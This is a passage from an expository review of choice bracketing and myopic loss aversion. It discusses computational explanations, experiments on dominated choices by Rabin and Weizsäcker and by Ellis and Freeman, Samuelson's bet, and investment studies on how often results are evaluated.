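Tversky and Kahneman's problem has only four combinations, which people can compare using addition, so computational hardness cannot directly explain why people choose A with D. Camara acknowledges that tractability does not limit what a person chooses from any one menu, because a method could have the right answer for that menu stored in memory. His theorem concerns how a person's choices vary across all possible menus.

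A defender can reply that people bring to the laboratory a habit suited to larger problems. Kőszegi and Matějka use a similar idea to explain why American drivers switch to a cheaper grade of petrol when all petrol prices rise. In their model, the switch makes sense if better grades also become relatively more expensive, but they note that this isn't true of petrol. They suggest that drivers follow a rule that works for most purchases and don't think about petrol separately.

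This reply is plausible, and it fits the fact that people avoided the mistake when the decisions were presented together. But a habit can be reasonable to have without being reasonable to follow in every case. Here the habit explains the mistake better than it excuses it, because adding the exception "with two small decisions, add up the results" would take very little effort.

The difficulty of comparing gambles doesn't justify narrow brackets either. Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose that two options are easier to compare when they are more alike and when one comes closer to dominating the other. By that measure, comparing B and C with A and D is about as easy as a comparison can be. Narrow bracketing spares her some addition but leaves her with harder comparisons, such as A with B, where she has to weigh certainty against a higher average.

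### Suboptimal and dominated results

Limited computation is a better excuse for suboptimal results than for dominated ones. Someone facing forty decisions about sums of money can choose the option with the highest expected value from each menu. This takes forty comparisons and never leads to a dominated result.

Camara's theorem doesn't require a tractable chooser to do anything riskier. Her separate utilities may be straight lines, so that she chooses by expected value, or curved, so that she can choose A with D. Camara's definition of rationality allows both because it doesn't require her to treat a pound from one source as equal to a pound from another. Limited computation therefore explains why she keeps her decisions separate, but not why she applies a curved utility to each.

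The best answer is that she may have good reason to be cautious. In the example with 98 tickets, choosing by expected value gives her the highest average winnings but only about a fifth of the best available utility. If the stakes were large, she might reasonably prefer a rule that risks an occasional dominated result to one that leaves her with nothing 98% of the time.

The greedy rule carries this risk. Suppose someone with £50 and logarithmic utility faces these decisions, which lead to the same final wealth as the logarithmic chooser's earlier pair:

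- Decision 1: a sure £37, or an even chance of nothing or £100
- Decision 2: a sure £93, or an even chance of £50 or £150

She takes the sure £37 because she slightly prefers a certain £87 to an even chance of £50 or £150, which she values at £86.60. In decision 2 she counts the £37 and takes the gamble, since she then values her final wealth at £180.19 instead of £180. The opposite choices would have paid £6 more whichever way the coin fell. Measured from her starting wealth, she still gets about 97% of the best available expected utility, well above the guaranteed half. If she had taken the decisions in the other order, the same rule would have led her to the best combination.

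She could catch this mistake with little computation. Forty decisions form only 780 pairs, and if each decision has two options, each pair has four combinations. Checking them all would find every pair of independent decisions in which her choices are dominated, though it would miss cases where she has to change three or more choices at once to do better. She can reasonably decline to consider all forty decisions together because there are too many combinations, but she should still make checks this simple when the stakes justify them.

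### What extra computing power buys

A more capable agent could consider more combinations, but each additional yes-or-no decision doubles the number of combinations. A thousand times as much computing power therefore widens a bracket by only about ten decisions if the agent checks every combination. An agent that divides 1,000 decisions into brackets of ten must check about 100,000 combinations in all. Brackets of twenty would require about 52 million, and a single bracket of all 1,000 decisions would require 2^1000, which is far beyond any computer.

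Camara says that an intractable problem is intractable both for a child and for "an expert aided by a supercomputer", so greater capability doesn't make bracketing unnecessary. Doubling the width of the brackets may also help the agent very little if most of the important connections are between a few decisions.

However, extra computing power goes further with methods that don't check every combination. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of decisions, so an agent with a thousand times the computing power can check all the pairs among about 32 times as many decisions. It can also use the extra power to find out which decisions are connected and bracket those together. A very capable agent would still have good reason to bracket, but it would have much less excuse for choosing a dominated pair.

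## Do people bracket narrowly?

Many people don't check a pair of decisions together, even though doing so takes only a few additions. In experiments with Tversky and Kahneman's two decisions, between 28% and 73% of participants chose the dominated pair, A with D. These people were not bracketing broadly, but it is harder to show that they were bracketing narrowly, which later experiments test directly.

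### How often people choose A with D

Tversky and Kahneman's respondents imagined payoffs of up to $1,000. About 85% took the sure gain, 87% took the gamble over the sure loss, and 73% made both choices. Rabin and Weizsäcker report that 60% of participants made both choices when the stakes were small and real.

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment at University College London with 190 people, mostly students. To make the losses feel real, they told participants a day in advance that they would receive £22 for coming and then added gains to this sum or subtracted losses from it. Each person saw one of four versions.

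| Version | People | A with C | A with D | B with C | B with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small stakes, real | 53 | 21% | 28% | 11% | 40% |
| Small stakes, hypothetical | 44 | 16% | 34% | 9% | 41% |
| Stakes 100 times larger, hypothetical | 48 | 15% | 54% | 8% | 23% |
| Small stakes, real, joint presentation | 45 | 11% | 0% | 38% | 51% |

Real money made little difference, since the gap between 28% and 34% could easily be chance. Larger stakes increased the share choosing A with D from 34% to 54%, which is less likely to be chance. But the large stakes were hypothetical, so the experiment can't show what people would do if they could really lose £1,000.

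The lower figures for small stakes don't mean that people bracketed more broadly. About half of these participants preferred B to A, so they wouldn't choose A and D however narrowly they bracketed. The 40% who chose B and D could have been bracketing narrowly or broadly. Some people may therefore have bracketed narrowly without being among the 28% who chose the dominated pair.

Joint presentation had the clearest effect. When participants chose from a single menu of the four combined results, nobody took A with D. This rules out random choice as an explanation, because random choosers would have picked A with D about a quarter of the time under either presentation.

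Rabin and Weizsäcker found the same pattern when they surveyed a representative sample of American households using hypothetical dollar payoffs. Of the 88 people shown the original pair as two decisions, 66% chose A with D, compared with 6% of the 86 shown the joint menu.

### Three more pairs

The survey also included three new pairs of decisions. Every gamble in them has two equally likely outcomes, separated by "or" in the table.

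| Pair | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Sure amount, then gamble | Gamble, then sure amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even | $0, or gamble on −$500 or +$600 | −$500, or gamble on −$1,000 or $0 | −$1,000 or $0 | −$1,000 or +$100 |
| No overall loss | +$1,500, or gamble on +$1,000 or +$2,100 | −$500, or gamble on −$1,000 or $0 | +$500 or +$1,500 | +$500 or +$1,600 |
| Sure $200 | +$850, or gamble on +$100 or +$1,600 | −$650, or gamble on −$1,550 or +$100 | −$700 or +$950 | −$550 or +$950 |

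In each pair, choosing the sure amount first and the gamble second is dominated by the opposite choices. With separate decisions, 50% of respondents chose the dominated combination in the break-even pair, 50% in the pair with no overall loss, and 40% in the sure-$200 pair.

In the pair where none of the four combinations can produce an overall loss, 67% of respondents still chose a gamble that could lose them $1,000 over a sure loss of $500. Someone who considered only totals would do this only if she liked taking risks with gains, and most people in other experiments do not. A narrow bracketer who takes risks to avoid losses would naturally choose the gamble.

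The sure-$200 pair consists of the two sure amounts, which together pay $200. No other combination has a higher average, so every broad bracketer who dislikes risk should take both. When people chose from a joint menu, 72% did, compared with only about a third when they made the two decisions separately.

Rabin and Weizsäcker also tried putting the two decisions on separate screens, with other questions in between. This made little difference. The dominated share fell from 53% to 44% in the break-even pair and rose from 36% to 43% in the sure-$200 pair. People seem to treat two decisions shown side by side much as they would if they saw them several minutes apart.

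### An unexplained result

Presenting the two decisions together nearly eliminated dominated choices in the original pair and the sure-$200 pair, but not in the break-even pair. There, 29% of people still chose an even chance of losing $1,000 or getting nothing over an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100.

Narrow bracketing can't explain this, because people who choose once from a single menu have nothing to combine. Rabin and Weizsäcker suggest that some people may prefer the gamble with fewer non-zero outcomes, or that a $1,000 loss may look larger beside a $100 gain. They don't consider either explanation good.

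If 29% choose the dominated gamble for reasons unrelated to bracketing, narrow bracketing may not explain all of the 50% who chose it with separate decisions. The effect of joint presentation is a better measure of narrow bracketing. It was about 21 percentage points in the break-even pair, compared with 60 in the original pair.

### The estimate of 89%

People who bracket narrowly may still avoid dominated results because their preferences happen to lead them to other choices, and some dominated choices come from other mistakes. The share of dominated choices can therefore understate or overstate narrow bracketing, so Rabin and Weizsäcker also estimated how common it was among all their survey respondents, including those who avoided dominated results.

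They first calculated the largest share of choices that broad bracketing could explain. Two groups of respondents faced both the break-even pair and the sure-$200 pair. One group saw the break-even pair as two decisions and the sure-$200 pair as a joint menu, and the other group saw the reverse. Both groups had the same 16 combinations available, so broad bracketers should have chosen each combination equally often in both groups. If 10% of one group and 4% of the other chose a given combination, broad bracketers could account for at most 4%. Seven of the 16 combinations include a dominated result, so broad bracketers who prefer more money would never choose them. Adding the lower figure for each of the other nine gives a maximum of 33%.

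This calculation allows for any attitude to risk but not for mistakes, so a broad bracketer who misreads the menu counts as evidence against broad bracketing. These groups faced the break-even pair, where people made many unexplained mistakes.

The 89% estimate comes from a statistical model that allows for mistakes. It assumes that people are either broad or narrow bracketers, and that both types usually, but not always, choose the option with the higher expected utility. Rabin and Weizsäcker looked for the utility curve and the mix of types that made the survey answers most likely. The best fit had 89% narrow bracketers and 11% broad ones, with a standard error of about five percentage points.

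The model's strongest assumption is that everyone has the same utility curve. Some people are much more cautious than others, and a broad bracketer with unusual tastes might make the same choices as a narrow bracketer with average ones, so the model could misclassify her. When Rabin and Weizsäcker allowed broad and narrow bracketers to have different curves, the estimated share of broad bracketers stayed at 11%, but the model still assumed that people of the same type had identical preferences.

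The assumption probably affects the exact figure more than the conclusion that most people bracket narrowly. A model with only narrow bracketers predicted 63% of the choices correctly, compared with 49% for a model with only broad bracketers and 45% for random choice.

Mathematical ability seems to make little difference to whether people bracket narrowly. Respondents who solved three mathematical problems correctly chose dominated combinations slightly less often than the others, and those who had taken a mathematics course at college chose them slightly more often, but neither difference was statistically significant. This counts against the idea that people bracket narrowly because they find the arithmetic difficult.

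### Why failing to bracket broadly is not enough

Choosing A with D rules out broad bracketing, but no choice in this experiment could rule out narrow bracketing, because each of the four combinations is one that some narrow bracketer would choose. For example, a narrow bracketer who always avoids risk would choose A with C, and one who always seeks it would choose B with D. The 89% estimate comes from comparing two explanations, so it can show that narrow bracketing fits the choices better than broad bracketing, but not that it fits them well.

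People could fail to bracket broadly in other ways. They might give some weight to the total and some to each separate result, as in the formula from Barberis, Huang and Thaler. They might make one choice narrowly and then adjust the other to suit it. Or they might follow a rule unrelated to either kind of bracketing.

In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) tested broad and narrow bracketing separately for each person. They ran three experiments with about 100 people each. Participants invested in risky assets, divided money between two strangers, or bought imaginary fruit that they could exchange for real money according to a known formula. Everyone made five decisions, some of which had two parts with separate budgets. The experimenters then picked one decision at random and paid out the total from all its parts.

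The fruit experiment included a decision with these two budgets:

- Budget 1 buys ten pieces of fruit, and apples and oranges cost the same.
- Budget 2 buys up to twelve oranges or eight apples, so two apples cost as much as three oranges.

The formula rewards a mixture of fruit. A narrow bracketer therefore buys five of each with budget 1, and four apples and six oranges with budget 2, for a total of nine apples and eleven oranges. If she had bought only apples with budget 1 and only oranges with budget 2, she would have had ten apples and twelve oranges. She spends part of each budget on the fruit that is relatively cheaper in the other, so her choices are dominated even though the decision involves no risk.

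### Testing both kinds of bracketing

When people divide money between strangers, an experimenter doesn't know what they want. Ellis and Freeman therefore used tests that depend only on whether a person's choices are consistent with one another. One participant might face these decisions:

- Divide $28 between strangers A and B.
- Divide $16 between A and B, and also divide ten tokens, each worth $1.20 to B but less to A.
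- Divide $16 between A and B, with nothing else to divide.

Suppose she gives each stranger $14 when she has $28. If she brackets broadly, she would also give each of them $14 in the two-part decision, by giving B all the tokens and $2, and A the other $14. If she brackets narrowly, she would divide the $16 the same way whether or not she also had tokens to divide. If she then splits both the $16 and the value of the tokens equally, each stranger gets less than $14, because every token she gives to A loses some of its value.

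The full tests extend this idea to all five decisions. Ellis and Freeman treat each part of a decision as a separate choice when testing for narrow bracketing, and the decision's total as one choice when testing for broad bracketing. A person passes either test if a single ranking could explain everything she chose. For the strangers and the risky assets, they also assume that she has no favourite between two strangers, or between two equally likely outcomes.

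In the three experiments, Ellis and Freeman found that 40–43% of participants made choices consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16% made choices consistent with broad bracketing. The tests allow a few errors. In the investment experiment, 23 of the 99 participants passed the narrow test with no errors, and 43 passed with two or fewer. Someone choosing at random had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing even with two errors allowed, which means few participants can have passed by luck.

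About half of the participants failed both tests. To classify them, Ellis and Freeman gave each model credit for coming close to a person's choices and took credit away if it would also have fitted many other choices. Without this adjustment, the mixed formula would look better than it should, because it permits many choices. Narrow bracketing best described 74% of people, broad bracketing 13% and the mixed formula 6%. None of the models described the rest well.

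About two people in five pass a strict test for narrow bracketing. The narrow model is the best available description of about three in four, but many of them made choices that a perfect narrow bracketer would not make.

Few people fit the mixed formula, which suggests that most are not broad bracketers who occasionally slip. In the 2020 version of their paper, Ellis and Freeman conclude that narrow bracketing may be best understood as a rule of thumb that people either use or don't.

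Averages can hide this difference between people. When participants divided the $16 alongside the tokens, the average split was $9.20 to $6.80, as if they cared little about equality. But the people classified as narrow bracketers split the money $8.25 to $7.75 on average, while the broad bracketers all split it $14 to $2 and used the tokens to make the strangers' totals exactly equal.

### Other explanations

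Broad bracketers in these experiments often have to spend a whole budget on one thing, so some people may fail the tests because they dislike extreme choices. Ellis and Freeman checked this by relaxing one of their tests of broad bracketing, so that people could pass if they came within two tokens of the extreme. The number who passed rose from seven to ten out of 99 in the investment experiment and stayed at 12 out of 102 in the experiment with strangers. A dislike of extremes therefore explains few of the failures.

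Participants also seem to have understood their goal. When they bought fruit with a single budget, 91% of their choices earned the most money possible. They had trouble only when they had to combine two budgets, and narrow bracketers earned $1.34 less than broad bracketers from those decisions.

Few people adjusted one choice to suit another. In the decision where budget 1 bought ten pieces of fruit, someone who started with that budget and bought five apples and five oranges would have done best to buy two apples and nine oranges with budget 2. Ellis and Freeman looked for this pattern with the budgets in either order and found it in only seven of the 101 participants. This is evidence that most people don't follow the greedy rule, since a greedy chooser takes account of what she has already bought.

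Not looking at both parts might also explain some narrow bracketing, but some people bracket narrowly even after looking at both. In online versions of the experiments, Ellis and Freeman recorded what participants looked at and encouraged some of them to examine both parts before choosing. The encouragement led more people to look at both, but few became broad bracketers. In one version of the investment experiment, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had seen all the information they needed to bracket broadly. A similar share of narrow bracketers in the online fruit experiment used a calculator to find the value of a combination they could only get by using both budgets. They had evidently thought about the total but still bracketed narrowly.

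Vorjohann (2020), in *Reference-dependent choice bracketing*, varied how easily participants could view two assets together. Each participant valued pairs of assets whose combined payoff depended on a coin toss. In one condition, participants could see both assets at once, and in the other they had to wait each time they switched between them. The delay had a relatively small effect on their valuations, possibly because people don't combine the assets even when they can see both at once, though a longer delay might have had a larger effect.

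In *Too risky to hedge*, Zheng and Zhou (2025) apply the question to hedging, where people take one risk to offset another. They point out that narrow bracketers would overlook the risks they already have and so miss opportunities to hedge. For example, a bet on rain is a form of insurance for someone who already stands to lose money if it rains, but a narrow bracketer would see only a gamble.

### Choices about work

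Fallucchi and Kaufmann tested bracketing with effort instead of gambles. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to decode sequences of letters into numbers. Each worker stated the lowest extra payment for which she would decode 15 more sequences. Three groups saw different versions of the choice:

| Group | Required work | Choice | Average extra payment |
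|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | Included in the choice | 15 sequences for $6, or 30 for more | $2.88 |
| Extras | 15 sequences, stated separately | No extra sequences for $4, or 15 extra for more | $2.07 |
| Extras only | None | No extra sequences for $4, or 15 extra for more | $2.31 |

The totals group and the extras group could choose from exactly the same combinations of work and pay, once the extras group's $2 completion fee is included. Broad bracketers would have asked for the same payment in both groups, but the extras group asked for 28% less. The extras group knew about the 15 required sequences, because the top of the page mentioned them, but they seem to have priced the additional work as if they would be starting fresh.

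Comparing the extras group with the extras-only group tests for narrow bracketing, because their menus are identical and only the required work differs. The extras group asked for $2.07 and the extras-only group for $2.31, which is weak evidence of a difference. If workers bracketed broadly and expected to be tired after the 15 required sequences, the extras group should have asked for more to do another 15.

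Fallucchi and Kaufmann also tried to help people bracket broadly by telling them that the extra sequences would come after the required ones. In one scenario the average payment rose from $2.70 to $2.96, but the evidence for an effect was again weak.

### When nobody can tell

These tests can't show how someone brackets if her preferences are additive, because narrow and broad bracketing then always lead to the same choices. A worker who wanted ten cents for every sequence would ask for $1.50 in all three groups, whichever way she bracketed.

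Fallucchi and Kaufmann therefore needed a task that becomes more unpleasant as people do more of it. Each sequence came with a new code, so workers couldn't make the job easier by memorizing the old one. An experiment with an easy task might have found no difference between the groups, and a reader could have mistaken that for evidence of broad bracketing.

What an economist infers about people's preferences also depends on how they bracket. Suppose someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If she brackets narrowly, she may be only slightly averse to risk. If she considers the gamble together with everything she owns, then, as Ellis and Freeman explain, her refusal implies extreme risk aversion, because $100 hardly changes her wealth. An economist therefore can't infer both her attitude to risk and her bracketing from this refusal alone. An experimenter has to vary one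 while holding the other fixed, which is much easier with a designed menu than with a record of what someone bought or invested in.

### From designed pairs to ordinary decisions

The experiments consistently show that most people bracket narrowly when given two small decisions to combine. Rabin and Weizsäcker think the tendency is probably stronger in ordinary life. Their participants saw both decisions together and knew the results would be added up, whereas people usually face decisions one at a time, without a reminder of the others.

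That is a reason to expect narrow bracketing outside the laboratory, but not to expect dominated results as often as in the experiments. The experimenters chose payoffs that would lead narrow bracketers with common attitudes to risk into a dominated combination, and Ellis and Freeman chose budgets that would make narrow and broad bracketers behave differently in every two-part decision.

The survey also shows that the rate of narrow bracketing is only loosely connected to the rate of dominated choices. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that 21% of men and no women bracketed broadly, yet men and women chose dominated combinations about equally often, because the men were more willing to gamble on losses. Measuring how often narrow bracketing leads to dominated results in ordinary life would require recording the decisions people face and the options they turn down.

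## How often results are evaluated

People often face the same kind of gamble many times, though they rarely face pairs of decisions as neatly matched as those in the experiments. An investor who owns shares takes a similar risk every month. If she judges each month's result separately, she may refuse a risk she would gladly take if she looked only at the total.

### Samuelson's colleague

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering some lunch colleagues a bet on a coin toss that would pay $200 if they won and cost $100 if they lost. One declined because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. He could easily lose a single toss, but he was almost sure to come out ahead over a hundred.

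Samuelson answered with a proof. Suppose the colleague maximizes expected utility and would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. If he had played 99 bets and could skip the last, he would skip it whatever had happened so far, so 99 bets are better for him than 100. By the same reasoning 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none. In symbols, if

½u(w + 200) + ½u(w − 100) < u(w)

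for every wealth w in the range, each further bet lowers his expected utility. The range is wide, since a hundred bets could cost him $10,000 or win him $20,000. Samuelson warns against stretching the theorem beyond this condition. Someone who would accept the bet once he was richer might reasonably agree to a long series now.

Samuelson thought his colleague had paid too much attention to the chance of coming out ahead. A person who always picks the option more likely to leave him better off would accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. His preferences can also be cyclic. Let X be a bet with a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, let Y be no bet, and let Z be a bet with a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. He prefers X to Y and Y to Z. But he also prefers Z to X, because if the two bets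 are independent, Z turns out better 74% of the time.

Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. Together, these bets win $50 on average, the same as the single large bet, but they can't lose more than $100 and will very rarely lose money overall.

### Rabin's reply

The theorem shows that the two preferences conflict, but it doesn't show which one is mistaken. In 2000, Matthew Rabin argued that an expected utility maximizer who refuses a small favourable bet at every level of wealth must also be absurdly cautious about large ones.

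His reasoning applies to Samuelson's bet. Suppose each extra dollar is worth no more to the colleague than the one before. He refuses the bet, so the $200 he might win is worth no more to him than the $100 he might lose. The last dollar he could win is therefore worth at most half as much as the last dollar he could lose, which is $300 away. If he refuses at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least half with every $300 he gains.

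If a dollar at his present wealth is worth one unit to him, the next $300 is worth at most 300 units, the $300 after that at most 150, then 75, and so on. Any win, however large, is therefore worth at most 600 units, while losing $600 takes away at least 600 units. So he would refuse an even chance of losing $600 or winning a billion dollars. Rabin gives an example with less generous odds, in which someone who always refuses an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,050 would also refuse an even chance of losing $20,000 or gaining any sum.

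Hardly anyone is that cautious, so hardly any expected utility maximizer meets the condition of Samuelson's theorem. Someone with logarithmic utility would accept the single bet if her total wealth were more than $200. This suggests that the colleague was right to want the hundred bets and should have accepted the single bet too. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) also challenges the view that accepting a long series of individually unacceptable bets is a fallacy.

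### Losses that weigh more than gains

The colleague's own explanation is close to what psychologists call loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Suppose he multiplies every loss by 2.5. One bet then scores

0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 100 = −25,

so he refuses it. If he evaluates two bets together, he has a 25% chance of winning $400, a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200. The pair scores

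0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 2.5 × 200 = +25,

and he accepts. Evaluated separately, the same two bets would score −50. The score improves because a win in one bet can cancel a loss in the other before he gives the loss its extra weight.

Anyone who weights losses between two and three times as heavily as gains will refuse one bet but accept two together. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, which combines 607 estimates from 150 articles, puts the average weight at 1.955. A person with that weight would narrowly accept the single bet, so the colleague must have been a little more averse to losses than average.

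Samuelson considered a similar possibility in a footnote, where he said a person's utility curve might have a corner at his current wealth, so that losing a dollar hurts much more than gaining one helps. Samuelson called this a quibble, because a gift of one dollar would move the person off the corner. In prospect theory, though, the corner moves with the person, because he measures gains and losses from his current wealth. He can therefore refuse Samuelson's bet at every level of wealth and still accept an even chance of losing $600 or winning $1,600.

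A loss-averse narrow bracketer refuses very small favourable bets that someone with a smooth utility curve would accept. He values an even chance of losing $1 or winning $2 at −25 cents. If he is offered a hundred of these bets, he refuses them all, giving up $50 on average to avoid almost no risk.

### Whether the refusal is dominated

If the colleague refuses a hundred of the original bets one by one, he gives up $5,000 on average. But his result isn't dominated, because playing could leave him worse off than refusing. He would lose money overall if he won 33 or fewer of the hundred tosses, and the probability of that is about 1 in 2,300. In about half of those cases he would lose only $100. The probability of losing more than $1,000 is about 1 in 62,000.

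Refusing is therefore merely suboptimal, and only for someone who finds these risks worth taking. Samuelson points out that a person living at the edge of subsistence might reasonably avoid any chance of a loss, however small. The colleague can't use this defence because he said he wanted the hundred bets. If he considers them one at a time, he ends up without a package he prefers to nothing.

### The premium of shares over bonds

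Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler (1995) used this idea to explain why shares have returned so much more than safer investments. *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (Larson, List and Metcalfe, 2016) reports that American shares returned an average of roughly 8% a year after inflation over the past century, compared with about 1% for nearly riskless securities. Shares are riskier, but standard models can explain such a large premium only if investors are implausibly averse to risk. Benartzi and Thaler proposed that investors are loss-averse and evaluate their returns often, a combination they called myopic loss aversion.

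Benartzi and Thaler worked backwards from the equity premium, the extra return on shares over bonds, to estimate how often investors would have to evaluate their returns to find the two equally attractive. Their estimate was about once a year.

A simplified calculation shows why the evaluation period matters. Suppose an investor weights losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains, shares return 8% a year on average, and a safe investment returns 1%. Share returns have a standard deviation of 20% a year, a historical figure for large American companies (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2016, *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*). If returns follow a normal distribution and she ignores compounding, she scores the two investments as follows, in percentage points.

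| She evaluates her returns | Chance that shares have fallen | Score for shares | Score for the safe investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 45% | −2.3 | +0.1 |
| Every year | 34% | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Every five years | 19% | +33.2 | +5.0 |

An investor would avoid shares if she checked her returns every month, but strongly prefer them to bonds if she checked every five years. If she checked once a year, she would find the two almost equally attractive at the historical premium, so she would hold both.

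Benartzi and Thaler inferred the one-year period from the premium, so the fit doesn't show that investors evaluate their returns once a year. The inferred period also depends on the weight given to losses. With the average weight of 1.955, the investor in this simplified version would be indifferent if she evaluated her returns every six or seven months. Better evidence comes from changing how often people evaluate their results and seeing whether they take more risk.

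### The first experiments

In *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, Gneezy and Potters (1997) gave students at Tilburg University a new sum of money in each of nine rounds. The students could bet any part of it on a lottery with a one-third chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it. One group chose a bet and saw the result in every round. The other group chose for three rounds at a time and then saw all three results.

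Grouping the rounds makes the lottery look safer. Someone who bets the same amount each time has a 67% chance of losing in any one round, but only a 30% chance of being behind after three. The students who chose for three rounds at a time bet 16.9 percentage points more of their money.

Thaler, Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and Alan Schwartz published a similar experiment the same year. As Hadar and colleagues describe it, participants divided a portfolio between a stock fund and a bond fund, and had to learn from experience what each fund paid. One group made 200 decisions that each lasted one period, a second made 25 that each lasted eight periods, and a third made five that each lasted forty. By the end, the group with 25 decisions held 28.7 percentage points more in the stock fund than the group with 200.

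The difference can appear before people have seen any results. In an experiment by Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, also described by Hadar and colleagues, participants could take a bet each day for five days, with an equal chance of winning $40 or losing $25. Half of those who decided about all five days in advance took the first day's bet, compared with 32% of those who decided one day at a time, although both groups had the same information on that day.

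Michael Haigh and John List (2005) tested professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. Larson and colleagues report that the traders showed the same tendency as students, despite their professional experience.

### Traders on a new platform

Larson and colleagues then tested professional currency traders who didn't know they were in an experiment. They invited the traders to try a new trading platform for two weeks, with £1,000,000 of imaginary money and a payment of £1 for every £500 of profit. The traders could hold cash or buy a fund linked to the value of the US dollar. Half saw the fund's price every second, and the other half every four hours. Everyone could trade at any time, so only the information differed.

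The two groups invested similar amounts at first, when they didn't yet know what the fund paid. Over the last fifth of the experiment, the traders who saw prices infrequently held 36.4% of their portfolios in the fund, compared with 27.4% for the others. Years of trading experience made no clear difference to the effect.

The infrequent group also made 53% more profit on average, but this is weak evidence about ordinary investing. Larson and colleagues had designed the fund to rise over time regardless of how the dollar moved, and because of one exceptional week it returned an average of 236% over the two-week periods. Anyone who held more of it was likely to earn more. A few traders with very large profits also seem to have pulled up the averages. The infrequent group's average profit was about £616,000, but a trader who did better than 90% of the group made only about £472,000.

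The evidence on risk taking is stronger than the evidence on profits, but it comes from only 151 traders. The analysis leaves out the 35% of registrants who never logged in, as well as people who never traded.

### A year of real returns

Beshears and colleagues found no effect when they made the conditions more like ordinary saving. They gave 597 American adults $325 each to divide among four real mutual funds, and paid them whatever the portfolio was worth a year later. They paid some participants to look at their returns every week and others every six months. Participants could move their money whenever they liked.

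People who expected reports every six months put 0.03 percentage points less into shares than those who expected weekly ones. The results rule out an increase of more than 3.6 points with 95% confidence. There was also no effect among the 47% of participants who turned down an even chance of winning $8 or losing $5, though these people should be especially prone to myopic loss aversion.

One weakness is that the six-monthly group still logged in about 18 times during the year, compared with 61 times for the weekly group. The contrast was large, but many people in both groups had a fairly good idea of how their money was doing.

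The year-long study also showed some participants a chart of past returns over single years and others a chart of returns over five-year periods. The five-year chart raised investment in American shares by 4.2 points but lowered investment in international shares by 6.2 points, because the best single years for international shares had been spectacular and the best five-year periods less so. Grouping results therefore doesn't always make a risky investment look better.

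In a second experiment, Beshears and colleagues investigated why their results differed from earlier ones. With Gneezy and Potters's lottery, people who chose for three rounds at a time bet 15.8 points more. The effect disappeared when a win paid 25% and a loss cost 10%, which is closer to a year's returns in the stock market. It also disappeared with the original lottery when a week passed between rounds.

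They suggest that the original lottery is unusually easy to think about in groups of three. A person expects one win and two losses, which turns three dollars into $3.50, and may wrongly feel almost sure of getting that result. Smaller gains and losses make the sum harder, and a delay makes the three rounds feel less like a set.

### A larger replication

In *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (2024), Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger suspected that the earlier experiments were too small to detect a weaker effect. They recruited 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria and registered their main analyses in advance. Each student completed one of six versions of the investment task, choosing and seeing results either every round or every three rounds. In some versions students received new money each round, while in others they started with one sum and carried their gains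 and losses forward, as real investors do.

| Possible returns | Rounds | Money carried forward | Extra share invested when choosing for three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| +250% or −100% | 9 | No | 11.6 points |
| +230% or −90% | 9 | No | 10.2 points |
| +25% or −10% | 9 | No | 7.0 points |
| +25% or −10% | 9 | Yes | 7.8 points |
| +25% or −10% | 30 | No | 5.9 points |
| +25% or −10% | 30 | Yes | 11.8 points |

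These figures adjust for differences between students, such as gender and attitude to risk. All six effects are statistically significant and range from 0.27 to 0.45 standard deviations across students, which researchers usually call small to medium. The estimates hardly changed when Schwaiger and colleagues analysed the data in other ways. They tried 13,824 combinations of reasonable methods, and more than 99% gave a significant effect.

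The fourth version uses the same returns as the one in which Beshears and colleagues found no effect. They tested 160 people, and an experiment of that size has only about a 40% chance of detecting the effect that Schwaiger and colleagues found. The earlier null result for modest returns may therefore have been due to chance.

Schwaiger and colleagues didn't test long delays, however. Their students finished in about ten minutes and saw each result almost at once, so the replication doesn't refute the year-long study. Within a single session, grouping three rounds seems to raise risky investment by roughly 6 to 12 percentage points, less than the first experiments suggested. Over a year, less frequent reports probably raise it by under four points, if at all.

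### Fewer decisions or fewer reports

In most of these experiments, participants who saw results less often also made fewer decisions, so either difference could have led them to take more risk.

Researchers disagree about whether the frequency of feedback or the frequency of decisions matters. Bellemare, Krause and colleagues (2004), in *Myopic Loss Aversion*, found that changing the feedback alone was enough to produce the effect. *An experimental analysis of myopic loss aversion* (2014) attributes most of the difference to when people decide and how freely they can change their investments, and only a little to how often they see results. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2026) reports two studies that varied feedback and decision frequency separately, with many more participants than earlier work. Both found that only the frequency of decisions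 accounted for the effect.

This would help explain the year-long study. Beshears and colleagues changed how often people saw reports but let everyone move their money at any time. If people take more risk because they make fewer decisions, less frequent reports should have had little effect. The currency traders' behavior is harder to explain, since they could also trade whenever they liked but invested more when they saw fewer prices. The 2026 result deserves more weight, given the small number of traders and the fund's strange returns.

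It also fits the idea of a bracket as a set of decisions. Someone who must choose one investment for three rounds has a reason to consider them together, whereas someone who only sees her results later can still consider each round separately. *Causes, consequences, and cures of myopic loss aversion* reports that people who start with a long or a short investment period tend to keep it. Those who change are more often willing to move from the long period to the short one, apparently because they like being free to decide again.

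## What narrow bracketing costs outside the laboratory

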